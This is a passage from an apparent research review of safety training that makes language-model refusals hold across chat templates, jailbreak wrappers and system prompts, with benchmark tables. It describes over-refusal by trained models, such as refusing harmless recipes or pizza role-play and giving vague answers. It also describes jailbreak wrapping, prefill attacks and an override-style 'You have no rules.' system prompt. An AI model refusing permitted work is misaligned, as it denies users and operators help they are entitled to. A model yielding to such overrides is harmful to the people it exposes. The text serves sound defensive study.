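With 80 two-turn questions, a model receives 160 grades, so a fall of 0.26 in the average is about 42 points in total. That total could come from seven answers dropping from a 7 to a 1, perhaps because the model refused, or from 42 answers each losing one point for clumsier writing.

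Chance could also account for the loss. If a question's grade typically shifts by two points in either direction between two versions of a model, the average over 80 questions has a standard error of 2/√80, or about 0.22. On that assumption, the loss of 0.13 after five epochs is smaller than one standard error, and the loss of 0.26 is only slightly larger than one. Jiang and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor error estimates. The two reminders in Self-Reminder also lowered the average grade by 0.21 points, and SafeDecoding lowered it by 0.35, so retraining did not clearly reduce helpfulness more than the alternatives, and it protected Vicuna far better.

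In an appendix, they repeat the training with instructions from AlpacaEval mixed in, and the MT-Bench score moves much more:

| Mix and length of training | Template missing | Fixed opening prefilled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 5 epochs | 0.6% | 81.4% | 5.37 |
| 80%, 5 epochs | 0.6% | 20.5% | 6.36 |
| 80%, 20 epochs | 0.6% | 73.1% | 5.26 |

Jiang and colleagues describe the percentages as the share of benign examples in one sentence and the share of adversarial examples in another. The adversarial share fits the results better, since the 20% mix protected Vicuna least. Either way, the same method left the model slightly better than before or about a point worse, depending on the settings. The benign answers may have caused the larger losses. The paper doesn't say who wrote them, and other developers' models became less helpful when trained on answers the models hadn't written themselves.

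Neither the main experiment nor the appendix tests for over-refusal, although there are good reasons to expect some. The main training set contained only harmful requests, and Xue and colleagues found that models trained this way also learn to refuse in response to the harmless wording in those requests. The model was also trained to give a stock refusal, which Kim and Kim found causes more over-refusal than varied refusals do.

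Every training example with a missing template ended in a refusal, so Vicuna could have learned to refuse any request that lacked the template. MT-Bench would not detect this if Jiang and colleagues ran it with the usual template. The problem would affect people who run an open model with slightly wrong role markers, which is an easy mistake to make. Running XSTest with and without the template would show whether Vicuna learned this, and would take only an afternoon.

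### Hiding the template during training

Better evidence on over-refusal comes from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, who worked with reasoning models. They noticed that safety training tied refusals partly to the template. To weaken this link, they passed each harmful training example through the model twice, the second time with a mask that stopped the model from reading the template tokens. The penalty for fine-tuning is:

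−log π(y | X) − 0.5 · log π(y | X with template hidden)

X is the full prompt and y is a safe answer. The second term starts in the third of five epochs. Liu and colleagues also added 627 harmless requests that use the sensitive words from the harmful requests, similar to Xue and colleagues' matched data.

They tested the two parts separately on a 7B model, with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL). In the table, "refused" covers anything short of full compliance, including an answer with needless warnings.

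| | Safe answers, template present | Safe answers, template removed | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning and knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 46.4% | 45.2% | 1.7% | 67.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 90.2% | 77.4% | 48.7% | 62.1% |
| with hidden template | 91.1% | 86.2% | 48.0% | 60.7% |
| with harmless contrasts | 85.9% | 71.5% | 28.0% | 63.2% |
| with both | 86.1% | 82.5% | 33.7% | 62.8% |
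| RL | 99.9% | 93.4% | 74.3% | 63.9% |
| with hidden template | 99.3% | 96.6% | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| with harmless contrasts | 98.4% | 85.5% | 28.7% | 65.1% |
| with both | 97.1% | 93.4% | 31.0% | 65.8% |

Ordinary safety training caused nearly all of the over-refusal. Also hiding the template made the model safer when prompted without one and left false refusals about where they were, but that level was already higher than any developer would accept. The models that were also trained with the harmless contrasts therefore give a more useful comparison. Among them, hiding the template raised safety without a template by 11 points and false refusals by 5.7 points after fine-tuning, and by 8 and 2.3 points after RL.

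Those increases come to 17 and 7 prompts out of 300, so they could be due to chance. The larger one may well be real, because when Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model three times, its false refusal rate varied by only about a percentage point. One possible cause is that they hid the template only for harmful examples during fine-tuning. In RL, they also hid it for good answers to harmless requests, and the increase was smaller. Two comparisons aren't enough to establish this, but hiding the template for both kinds of request would take a developer little extra work.

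Liu and colleagues emphasise that their full method cut the gap between safety with and without the template by up to 72%. That gap can be misleading, since it was smallest before safety training, when the model was unsafe either way. After RL, the full method was no safer without a template than plain RL (93.4% for both), but false refusals fell from 74.3% to 31.0%. They don't report separate false refusal rates with the template removed, so this study also doesn't test whether a model learns to refuse in unfamiliar layouts.

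The format of harmless training data can also affect safety. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained small models to imitate larger ones on harmless instructions. They found that training with the chat template improved instruction-following more than training with plain text did, but also weakened refusals more.

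### Answering the altered prompt like the plain one

A model that refuses a plain request but answers it inside a role-play can supply its own correction. In *consistency training*, the model's answer to the plain prompt becomes the target for the altered one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions. The simpler one, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), is ordinary fine-tuning with this penalty:

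−log π(y | altered prompt), where y comes from π₀(· | plain prompt)

Irpan and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in several kinds of jailbreak. They kept the pairs in which the model before training, again written π₀, refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples for each model.

The second version, activation consistency training (ACT), penalises the squared distance between the model's internal activations for the two prompts, measured over the text they share at the end. It therefore needs no written answers.

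The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, including DPO with the plain-prompt refusal as the preferred answer and fine-tuning on refusals from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. The d' and c values are calculated from WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak, with every failed attack counted as a refusal. Prompts in both sets are adversarially worded, so the harmful and harmless requests are more alike in form than in most such comparisons.

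| | ClearHarm attack success | WildGuardTest attack success | XSTest answered | Harmless WildJailbreak answered | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| Older model's refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 2.2 | 0.0 |

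BCT hardly changed d', so its large gain in safety on these tests came almost entirely from refusing more. The small differences in d' don't mean much, because the original model refused only about two of the 105 WildJailbreak prompts, and one more refusal would have lowered its d' by nearly 0.2. The fall in WildJailbreak answers from 98.1% to 73.1% is far too large to be chance. The fall on XSTest, about ten prompts out of 86, is less certain.

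The WildJailbreak result is what one would expect from the training data. Every jailbreak wrapping came with a harmful request and a refusal, so the model learned to treat the wrapping itself as a reason to refuse. The method is meant to make the model ignore the wrapping, but refusing everything written in a jailbreak style also fits the data.

Irpan and colleagues left out harmless examples so they could compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding some would fix the over-refusal. They chose the training run with the best balance of safety and helpfulness on other test sets. Some of the other runs lost less helpfulness but gained less safety. The loss of helpfulness also varied by model. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT cut ClearHarm attack success from 76.4% to 11.0%, left XSTest at 93.0%, and lowered the WildJailbreak answer rate from 97.1% to 89.4%, while d' rose from about 1.8 to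 2.1.

General knowledge held up on Gemma but may not have on Gemini. After BCT, Gemini scored 85.4% on MMLU, whereas the original model scored 90.3% in the paper's separate experiments on sycophancy (agreeing with a user's wrong opinion). If the test conditions were the same, the drop is a real loss. BCT against sycophancy, which used ordinary answers to questions as training targets, lowered Gemini's score by only 1.2 points. This suggests that training only on refusals harms general knowledge more than consistency training itself does.

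### Correcting the model's own answers

In BCT the model learns from fixed answers that it wrote before training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this encourages memorisation. In their method, the model answers the altered prompt afresh at each step, and a frozen copy that sees only the plain prompt scores every token of the answer:

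δ = log π(token | altered prompt, answer so far) − log π₀(token | plain prompt, answer so far)

Training pushes δ down. Suppose the model begins its answer to a disguised request with "Sure", a token it gave a probability of 60%. If the frozen copy gives "Sure" a probability of 0.1% after the plain request, δ is about 6.4, and training makes "Sure" much less likely. When both give a token the same probability, δ is zero and training does not adjust that probability.

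They trained on 100 harmful requests and their jailbroken versions. To test each defended model, they trained a separate attacker model against it and gave the attacker 40 attempts at each of 83 other requests. The table also shows scores on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MATH-500 and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions, such as those about length or format.

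| | Attack success | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| BCT | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| On-policy | 0.0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| BCT | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| On-policy | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, original | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
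| BCT | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| On-policy | 0.0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

The protection is impressive, since the attacker could adapt to each model, but "minimal capability degradation" understates the losses. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on GPQA and 22 on MATH-500. All three models lost between 8 and 16 points on IFEval, a drop that an operator who needs answers in a fixed format would notice.

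On-policy training usually did less damage than BCT, and sometimes much less. BCT may look worse here than it needs to because Han and colleagues ran it for five to nine passes over their 100 pairs, whereas Irpan and colleagues made a single pass over a larger set. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The scores of 3.5% and 16.7% suggest that the models often failed to give a usable answer. Han and colleagues say that gpt-oss-20b over-refused much more after BCT, which could explain why its score fell so far.

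However, they give no over-refusal rate for any model trained against jailbreaks. They tested over-refusal only on models trained to mention relevant hazards, such as the risk of a toddler choking on whole cherry tomatoes. On harmless questions about similar subjects, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81 after on-policy training, while the other two models did at least as well as before. The judge marked only one-sentence refusals as failures, so an unhelpful two-paragraph answer would have passed.

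### Copying the mistakes too

Consistency training can't improve a model's judgement beyond what it shows on plain prompts. If it worked perfectly, the model would refuse an altered request exactly as often as the plain one, and this would include harmless requests if the training covered them. Before training, Gemini failed to answer about one in ten of the XSTest prompts. A developer who added altered forms of those prompts to the training data, with the model's own responses as targets, would train the model to repeat the same wrong refusals in every form. Users who had got a proper answer by rephrasing the question would no longer be able to.

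This didn't happen in either set of jailbreak experiments, because the training pairs contained only harmful requests. XSTest prompts are also plain questions with no wrapping, so perfect copying would have left Gemini's score on them at 89.5%. The fall to 77.9% must therefore have come from refusals spreading beyond the training data.

A developer could first correct the plain answers, either by removing mistaken refusals from the targets or by replacing them with helpful answers. But someone would then have to decide which refusals are mistaken, and part of the method's appeal is that the model supplies its own targets. If a developer has already reduced over-refusal on plain prompts, however, consistency training could carry the improvement over to altered ones. Irpan and colleagues similarly point out that a developer can generate new targets whenever its policy changes.

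Someone also has to decide which parts of a prompt the model should ignore. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the plain request is for a phishing script, and the altered one is for a film scene in which a scammer tries to trick a victim. The trained model refuses to write the scene, as intended, but a screenwriter who wants it for a film could send the same message in good faith. A model that learns to disregard context in general will also disregard context that should have changed its answer. The title of a later paper, *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), refers to the same concern.

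## Safety without a system prompt, and what operators can still change

A missing chat template or a role-play wrapper shouldn't affect whether a model refuses, but operators write system prompts to change what the model does. If training makes refusals hold under every system prompt, operators may lose some of that control, and an over-refusal test with one fixed system prompt won't detect the loss. In 2023, Meta trained safety into Llama 2 without a system prompt and found that the method could make the model answer harmless questions vaguely or refuse them. Later researchers trained models to follow an operator's own safety rules with a small loss in general ability. Nobody seems to have measured how much of this control operators keep after invariance training.

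### Answers written under a safety prompt

Meta's method was *safety context distillation*, which its researchers explain in *Llama 2* (2023). They put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a harmful request and let the model answer. Then they removed the instruction and trained the model to give the same answer without it. The penalty is:

−log π(y | x), where y comes from π₀(· | safety prompt, x)

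As before, π₀ is the model before this training. Consistency training has the same form, but it trains the model to answer an altered request as it would the plain one. Context distillation trains the model to answer the plain request as it would with the safety prompt, so any excessive caution the prompt causes becomes part of the model.

Meta generated the safety prompts from templates, using adjectives such as "responsible", "respectful" and "wise". For some requests, the prompt also included the type of risk and an outline of a suitable answer. Answers written with these tailored prompts scored higher on Meta's safety reward model, a separate model trained on human judgements of which answers were safest.

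Distillation on ordinary requests made answers worse and caused more false refusals, so Meta used it only on adversarial requests. Some good answers still became vague. In one example, a user asks whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are "fat and lazy". The model without distillation explains that the symbol came from a cartoon by Thomas Nast, while the distilled model objects to the stereotype and never explains the symbol.

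To limit this damage, Meta kept a distilled answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the original. But the filter didn't measure usefulness, and a needless refusal can score well on safety.

In an example from another of Meta's experiments, the user gave the model the role of a woman with strong opinions about pizza and suggested getting a slice after work. A version trained without safety data accepted, and its reply scored 0.58 for safety and 0.84 for helpfulness. The version trained with the most safety data declined, partly because the user had called pineapple on pizza an abomination. Its refusal scored 0.70 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness, and Meta's filter would have selected it over the other reply.

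### False refusals in Llama 2

Meta measured false refusals while varying the amount of safety data. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples in the training mix and added between none and all of its roughly 100,000 safety examples. It then used a classifier to detect refusals in the answers to two sets of harmless prompts.

On the ordinary prompts, the false refusal rate ranged from 0.006% (one refusal) to 0.05% (eight), which implies a test set of about 16,000 prompts. On 210 borderline prompts, chosen because they sounded dangerous, it ranged from 15% to 27%. Both rates rose with the amount of safety data. In one case, the model refused to give a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, because it mistook the request for one about cocaine. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same, so it would not have revealed the extra refusals.

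These figures cover safety training as a whole, so they don't show how much distillation contributed. *Llama We Doing This Again?*, a commentary posted on LessWrong when the model came out, called the lower one, 0.05%, "clearly very false" and cited problems found in early public testing. The rate and the test results could both be accurate, since people who test a new model tend to try borderline questions, and the model refused those hundreds of times more often than ordinary ones.

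Llama-2-70b-chat refused far fewer safe XSTest prompts when Röttger and colleagues left out the default system prompt, which added instructions to be cautious to a model already trained to be cautious. According to the code page for Meta's *Llama 2*, the company recommended removing the prompt as the default after users complained about false refusals. Meta listed "overly broad instructions to be cautious" as one cause of these refusals, and kept the prompt as an example for people who wanted to experiment.

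Operators could delete that prompt, but the false refusals that remained without it were much harder for them to fix, because these came from caution the model had learned in training, which operators could not remove.

By the time of Llama 4, Meta was recommending system prompts for the opposite purpose. *Suggested System Prompt*, a copy of its guidance for that model, recommends a good system prompt to reduce false refusals and "preachy" language. This works only if the model's refusals still respond to the system prompt. If training made them identical under every system prompt, operators would lose this remedy, just as prefill-recovery training can stop prefills from getting past a mistaken refusal.

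### Teaching the policy as well as the answer

A short instruction to be responsible gives a model little help in deciding which questions about drugs or weapons it should answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that uses the actual safety policy instead. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without safety data. For each training conversation, it puts the relevant part of its policy in the system prompt and has the model reason about the request before answering. It then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on the reasoning and the answer together:

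−log π(z, y | x), where z and y come from π₀(· | policy, x)

Here, z stands for the reasoning. Because the reasoning refers to the policy, the model learns the rules and how to apply them, and can recall them later without the policy in its context. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, a reward model with access to the policy scores the answers.

OpenAI argues that models trained only on labelled examples have to infer the rules from them, which leads to poorly placed boundaries between what they refuse and what they answer. A written policy can state that the model may explain how a poison works but may not help someone obtain it. That should help with over-refusal, since the policy gives the model a reason to answer a question that only sounds harmful.

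The published results support this only loosely. OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using StrongREJECT for jailbreaks and XSTest for over-refusal, and reported that o1 did better on both. But these are finished products that differ in many ways, so o1 might over-refuse less because it reasons better in general, not because of its safety training.

XSTest was also fairly easy by then. The over-refusal score in OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) measures only how often a grading model judged that o1 had complied with harmless requests.

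Smaller models that learn from a larger model's safety reasoning may benefit less. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) studied seven teacher models and six students. The students remained less safe and less generally useful than their teachers, and could keep unsafe behaviors from their base models even after learning the teacher's way of reasoning. A correction applied while the students answered reduced attack success by an average of 28.2% to 35.4%, depending on the benchmark.

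*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two versions of a 7B DeepSeek model, one safety-trained with SafePATH and the other with STAR-1. Both always responded safely when the harmful request appeared whole in a long text. When they had to piece the request together from fragments, 18% of the SafePATH version's responses and 45% of the STAR-1 version's were unsafe. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, STAR-1 had also made the model over-refuse much more. So training a model to reason about safety does not reliably prevent unsafe responses or over-refusal.

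A model can still adapt to operators when the policy is removed from the prompt. The policy could allow exact doses for hospital services, and the training data could include conversations in which the operator is a hospital. The model would then learn when the system prompt should change its answer. Without such cases, it learns to apply the same limits to everyone.

### A pharmacist and an impostor

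Operators can have legitimate reasons to change a model's defaults. A service for clinicians may need frank detail about overdoses, and a children's reading app may need stricter limits on violence. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, the companies' published rules for their models, both let operators change some default behaviours but keep other limits fixed. Telling the model that it has no rules is not a legitimate change of this kind, and invariance training is meant to stop it from working.

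Suppose someone asks what dose of a common sedative would be fatal, and the developer wants the model to refuse unless it has a good reason to answer. The table compares the right response with the one the model would learn if it were trained to give the same refusal under every system prompt.

| System prompt | Right response | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuse and offer support | Refuse |
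| "You have no rules." | Refuse and offer support | Refuse |
| "You answer questions from hospital pharmacists." | Give the toxic range and how to treat an overdose | Refuse |

The pharmacist's row teaches the model to ignore a good reason in the system prompt. Leaving the row out would not solve the problem, because the two remaining rows fit two rules equally well: ignore the system prompt always, or ignore it unless it gives a good reason. The first rule is simpler. The developer needs to keep the row and change its target to a frank answer.

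This kind of training is less likely to undermine an operator's stricter limits, because it doesn't penalise extra refusals, such as those a children's app might request. Those limits could weaken if the developer extended the method to harmless requests and trained the model to give the same answer under every system prompt. The model would then describe a battle to a six-year-old much as it would to an adult.

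The pharmacist's case is harder because an impostor can write the same sentence. The model sees only text and can't check who wrote it, so a prompt that unlocks the answer for a hospital also unlocks it for anyone else who controls the system prompt. Even a model trained to recognize which reasons would justify an answer can't tell whether a stated reason is true.

### What system prompts change in current models

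Gupta and Tanwisuth measured how much refusals depend on the system prompt in 13 existing models. They wrote eight kinds of system prompt, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking about unclear ones. They wrote each kind at three levels of detail, with three wordings per level, for a total of 72 prompts. One vague refusal prompt was "Be safety-first when responding." Explicit refusal prompts listed the requests to refuse, and the most detailed ones also included instructions for uncertain cases. They also tested the models with no system prompt.

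For the refusal analysis, ten open-weight models responded to the same 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests from XSTest and HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Three leading commercial models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) responded to only 28 to 30 requests each because of the expense, so their individual results are much less certain.

The next table gives effect sizes for discriminability (d') and response bias (c). Each number is the share of variation that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain.

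| | Effect on d' | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Kind of system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Level of detail | 0.014 | 0.188 |
| Kind of system prompt, ten open-weight models only | 0.063 | 0.360 |
| Level of detail, ten open-weight models only | 0.002 | 0.260 |

System prompts mainly changed how readily the models refused. The kind of prompt also had a small effect on d', which averaged 2.46 with prompts that asked for direct answers and 2.25 with prompts that stressed evidence. The direction of such differences varied between models. The effect of prompt detail on d' could be due to chance.

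The shift in c was much more consistent. All 13 models were readier to refuse with refusal prompts (average c of 0.302) than with direct-answer prompts (0.553). To see what this means in practice, we can turn the formulas for d' and c around:

z(H) = d'/2 − c

z(F) = −d'/2 − c

At a d' of 2.37, which is roughly the average, switching from a direct-answer prompt to a refusal prompt would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 81%, and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. A published over-refusal rate therefore applies only to the system prompt used in the test, and an operator with a more cautious prompt can expect a higher rate.

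More detailed prompts also led to more refusals. Averaged over all eight kinds, c fell from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for those with a fallback rule. This evidence suggests that an operator who replaces a vague instruction with carefully worded conditions will mostly get more refusals rather than better judgement.

The labels behind these results came from a small Llama model that classified each response without seeing the request. A human who checked 105 responses agreed with 72 of the labels. Agreement was lowest for responses that declined part of a request and offered something safer. The human put 27 responses in this group, and the model's label matched for only five of them. The model labelled some of the others as refusals and some as ordinary answers, which would affect both d' and c.

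If the main finding is right, training that removes the effect of system prompts would fix one threshold for every operator without reducing the model's discriminability much. A homework helper that can tolerate some false refusals would get the same threshold as a security firm that can't, and training data made up of refusals would probably push that threshold towards the strict end. Gupta and Tanwisuth didn't train any models, so this is only a prediction from how models without such training respond.

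Their measure of discriminability also doesn't capture the value of information from an operator. Each request is labelled harmful or harmless regardless of the system prompt, and the prompts set general priorities without describing the users. If a prompt established that the user was a pharmacist, the right response to the sedative question would change, but a model that answered it would still be marked as missing a harmful request, and its d' would fall. A test of legitimate steering has to change the correct answer along with the prompt.

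### Training models to follow an operator's limits

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024), from Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft, presents a training method and a test based on this principle. The operator writes a *safety config*, a description of allowed and forbidden content that goes in the system prompt. In one config, a game studio allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs.

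The training method, CoSAlign, pairs each request with several configs, including some that allow its risks and some that don't, so the right answer depends on the config. Zhang and colleagues sorted risks into eight categories, such as violence and privacy violations. A config can allow any combination of them, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possibilities, and ten templates turn these into 2,560 different texts.

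GPT-4o and a copy with its safety training removed wrote candidate answers. Judge models then identified the risks in each answer and checked whether it addressed the request, which gave an error score:

error = α · (allowed risks) + β · (disallowed risks) + γ · (1 if the request is not addressed)

The penalty β is the largest and α the smallest. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 1 and β is 3, and a user asks for a battle scene:

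| Answer | Error if violence is allowed | Error if violence is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Bloody battle scene | 0.1 | 3 |
| Battle scene without violence | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | 1 | 1 |

The scoring ranks the bloody scene above a refusal for the game studio, but below a refusal for a children's publisher. A model can't learn both preferences without reading the config, so same-refusal training lacks these cases. The scoring still leans slightly towards caution, because the tame scene scores highest even for the studio, provided the judge accepts it as an answer to the request.

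Zhang and colleagues trained on about 122,000 pairs of better and worse answers, first by ordinary fine-tuning on the better answers and then with DPO. They left weapons, drugs and sexual content out of the training configs to test the model on unfamiliar configs.

Their main measure, the CoSA-Score, multiplies an answer's helpfulness, from 0 to 1, by +1 if it keeps to the config and −1 if it doesn't. A refusal scores zero either way. The table gives the share of answers that were helpful and kept to the config, then the share that were helpful but broke it. The rest were refusals or otherwise unhelpful.

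| | Familiar configs: kept / broke | Unfamiliar configs: kept / broke | CoSA-Score, familiar / unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, config in the prompt | 23.7% / 2.0% | 14.7% / 2.9% | 0.182 / 0.091 |
| With five worked examples added | 28.6% / 1.8% | 20.2% / 3.0% | 0.217 / 0.141 |
| CoSAlign, fine-tuning only | 47.5% / 17.2% | 40.4% / 15.8% | 0.238 / 0.189 |
| CoSAlign, full method | 52.0% / 5.2% | 42.8% / 8.0% | 0.408 / 0.293 |
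| GPT-4o, config in the prompt | 32.8% / 0.8% | 28.7% / 1.8% | 0.264 / 0.212 |
| GPT-4o without safety training, config in the prompt | 51.9% / 24.1% | 48.1% / 28.6% | 0.226 / 0.142 |

The full CoSAlign method more than doubled the share of Llama's answers that were helpful and stayed within the config's limits. Rule-breaking answers also became more common, mainly because the model answered more often. Among its helpful answers, the share that broke the rules went from 8% to 9% for familiar configs and stayed at about 16% for unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o without its safety training gave a similar number of acceptable answers, but about a third of its helpful answers broke the rules. CoSAlign therefore seems to have taught Llama to use the config, not just to refuse less.

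These scores combine looser and stricter limits, and Zhang and colleagues give an example of each. In a config for a public prosecutor, a user asks why all the victims in a case might be male college students of colour. The original Llama model refuses because the information could help someone discriminate, while the CoSAlign model suggests possible motives, including a hate crime. In a config for a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, a user asks for a story about someone who opens a bar. The bar serves beer and wine in the story from a Llama model with ordinary fine-tuning, but juice, coffee and tea in the CoSAlign model's story.

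A second test used five configs and 200 requests written by people, with human judges. The CoSAlign model's answers were helpful and within the config's limits 77.0% of the time, and helpful but outside them 8.0% of the time. The figures for the fine-tuned Llama with five worked examples were 64.5% and 23.5%. Requests that a config allowed only in part were the hardest for both models, though the test had just 21 of them.

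The effect on general ability was small. Llama's average over four tests fell by 0.9 points out of 100. The largest drop was in MT-Bench, from 8.36 to 8.19 on its usual ten-point scale. Average safety on four sets of harmful requests stayed at 98.7%. These sets don't measure whether the model became more or less likely to refuse harmless requests from an operator who supplies no config.

Training a model to obey system prompts in general doesn't seem to be enough to let operators change its safety limits. *Instruction hierarchy* training teaches a model to follow the system prompt over a conflicting user request. Zhang and colleagues believe that GPT-4o-mini had this training, yet adding a safety config and further instructions lowered its CoSA-Score from 0.281 to 0.251, and adding five examples lowered it to 0.222.

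### Protecting the operator's instructions during safety training

Safety training can also include a direct penalty for weakening the operator's prompt. Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Sysformer*, leave the language model unchanged and train a small network that adjusts the system prompt for each request. The network works on the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. It learns to produce refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, with this extra penalty:

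‖Ŝ − S‖²

S is the operator's original prompt in embedding form, and Ŝ is the adjusted version. The penalty grows with the distance between them. In one variant, the training target for a harmless request is the model's answer under the original prompt, which should also help preserve what the operator wanted.

On five open models, Sharma and colleagues report gains of up to 80% in refusals of harmful requests and up to 90% in compliance with harmless ones. The harmless requests came from JailbreakBench, which leaves only 30 for testing after the train-test split. The distance penalty is only a rough guide to whether the operator keeps control, because a small change to the embeddings might cancel an instruction about pharmacists, while a larger one might change only the tone. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the model still follows the instruction.

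That check is also missing for configuration-invariant refusal training. The studies of prefill recovery, altered templates and consistency training didn't measure whether operators could make legitimate changes before and after training. A researcher could run Zhang and colleagues' 200 handwritten requests on a model before and after invariance training, along with system prompts that try to unlock content no operator should get. If the training worked as intended, the added prompts would stop working and the share of helpful, permitted answers would stay near 77%. If that share fell too, the model would have learned to ignore operators.

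Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompts would give a second measurement with little extra work. The average gap in c between their direct-answer and refusal prompts was about 0.25. If invariance training reduced this gap to zero without raising d', operators would lose a way to adjust how readily the model refuses, and the model would be no better at recognising harmful requests.

### Who gets to write the config

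A model that follows its config closely will also follow a bad config, so Zhang and colleagues keep the decision about what to allow outside the model. An authorised person at the operator, such as a safety specialist, submits a config. The model's provider reviews it, changes it if necessary and returns a version of the service with the approved text built in. Ordinary users can send requests to that service but can't edit the config or reach the adjustable model directly.

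This would deal with the impostor in the pharmacist example, because the provider can ask for evidence that the customer runs a hospital service. But it takes staff time for every config, and a small developer might wait days for a change it could otherwise make by editing one sentence. A provider could reasonably let operators tighten limits without review and check only requests to loosen them.

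Providers can also filter the answers. When the CoSAlign model checked its own answers against the config and replaced those it judged unsafe with refusals, helpful answers that broke familiar configs fell from 5.2% to 3.0%. Helpful answers that followed them also fell, from 52.0% to 45.5%, so the filter removed about three good answers for each bad one.

None of this protects an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads it can write any config and leave out the filter. The developer must choose between refusals that no system prompt can change, even the hospital's, and a model that gives the hospital's answer to anyone who claims to be a hospital.
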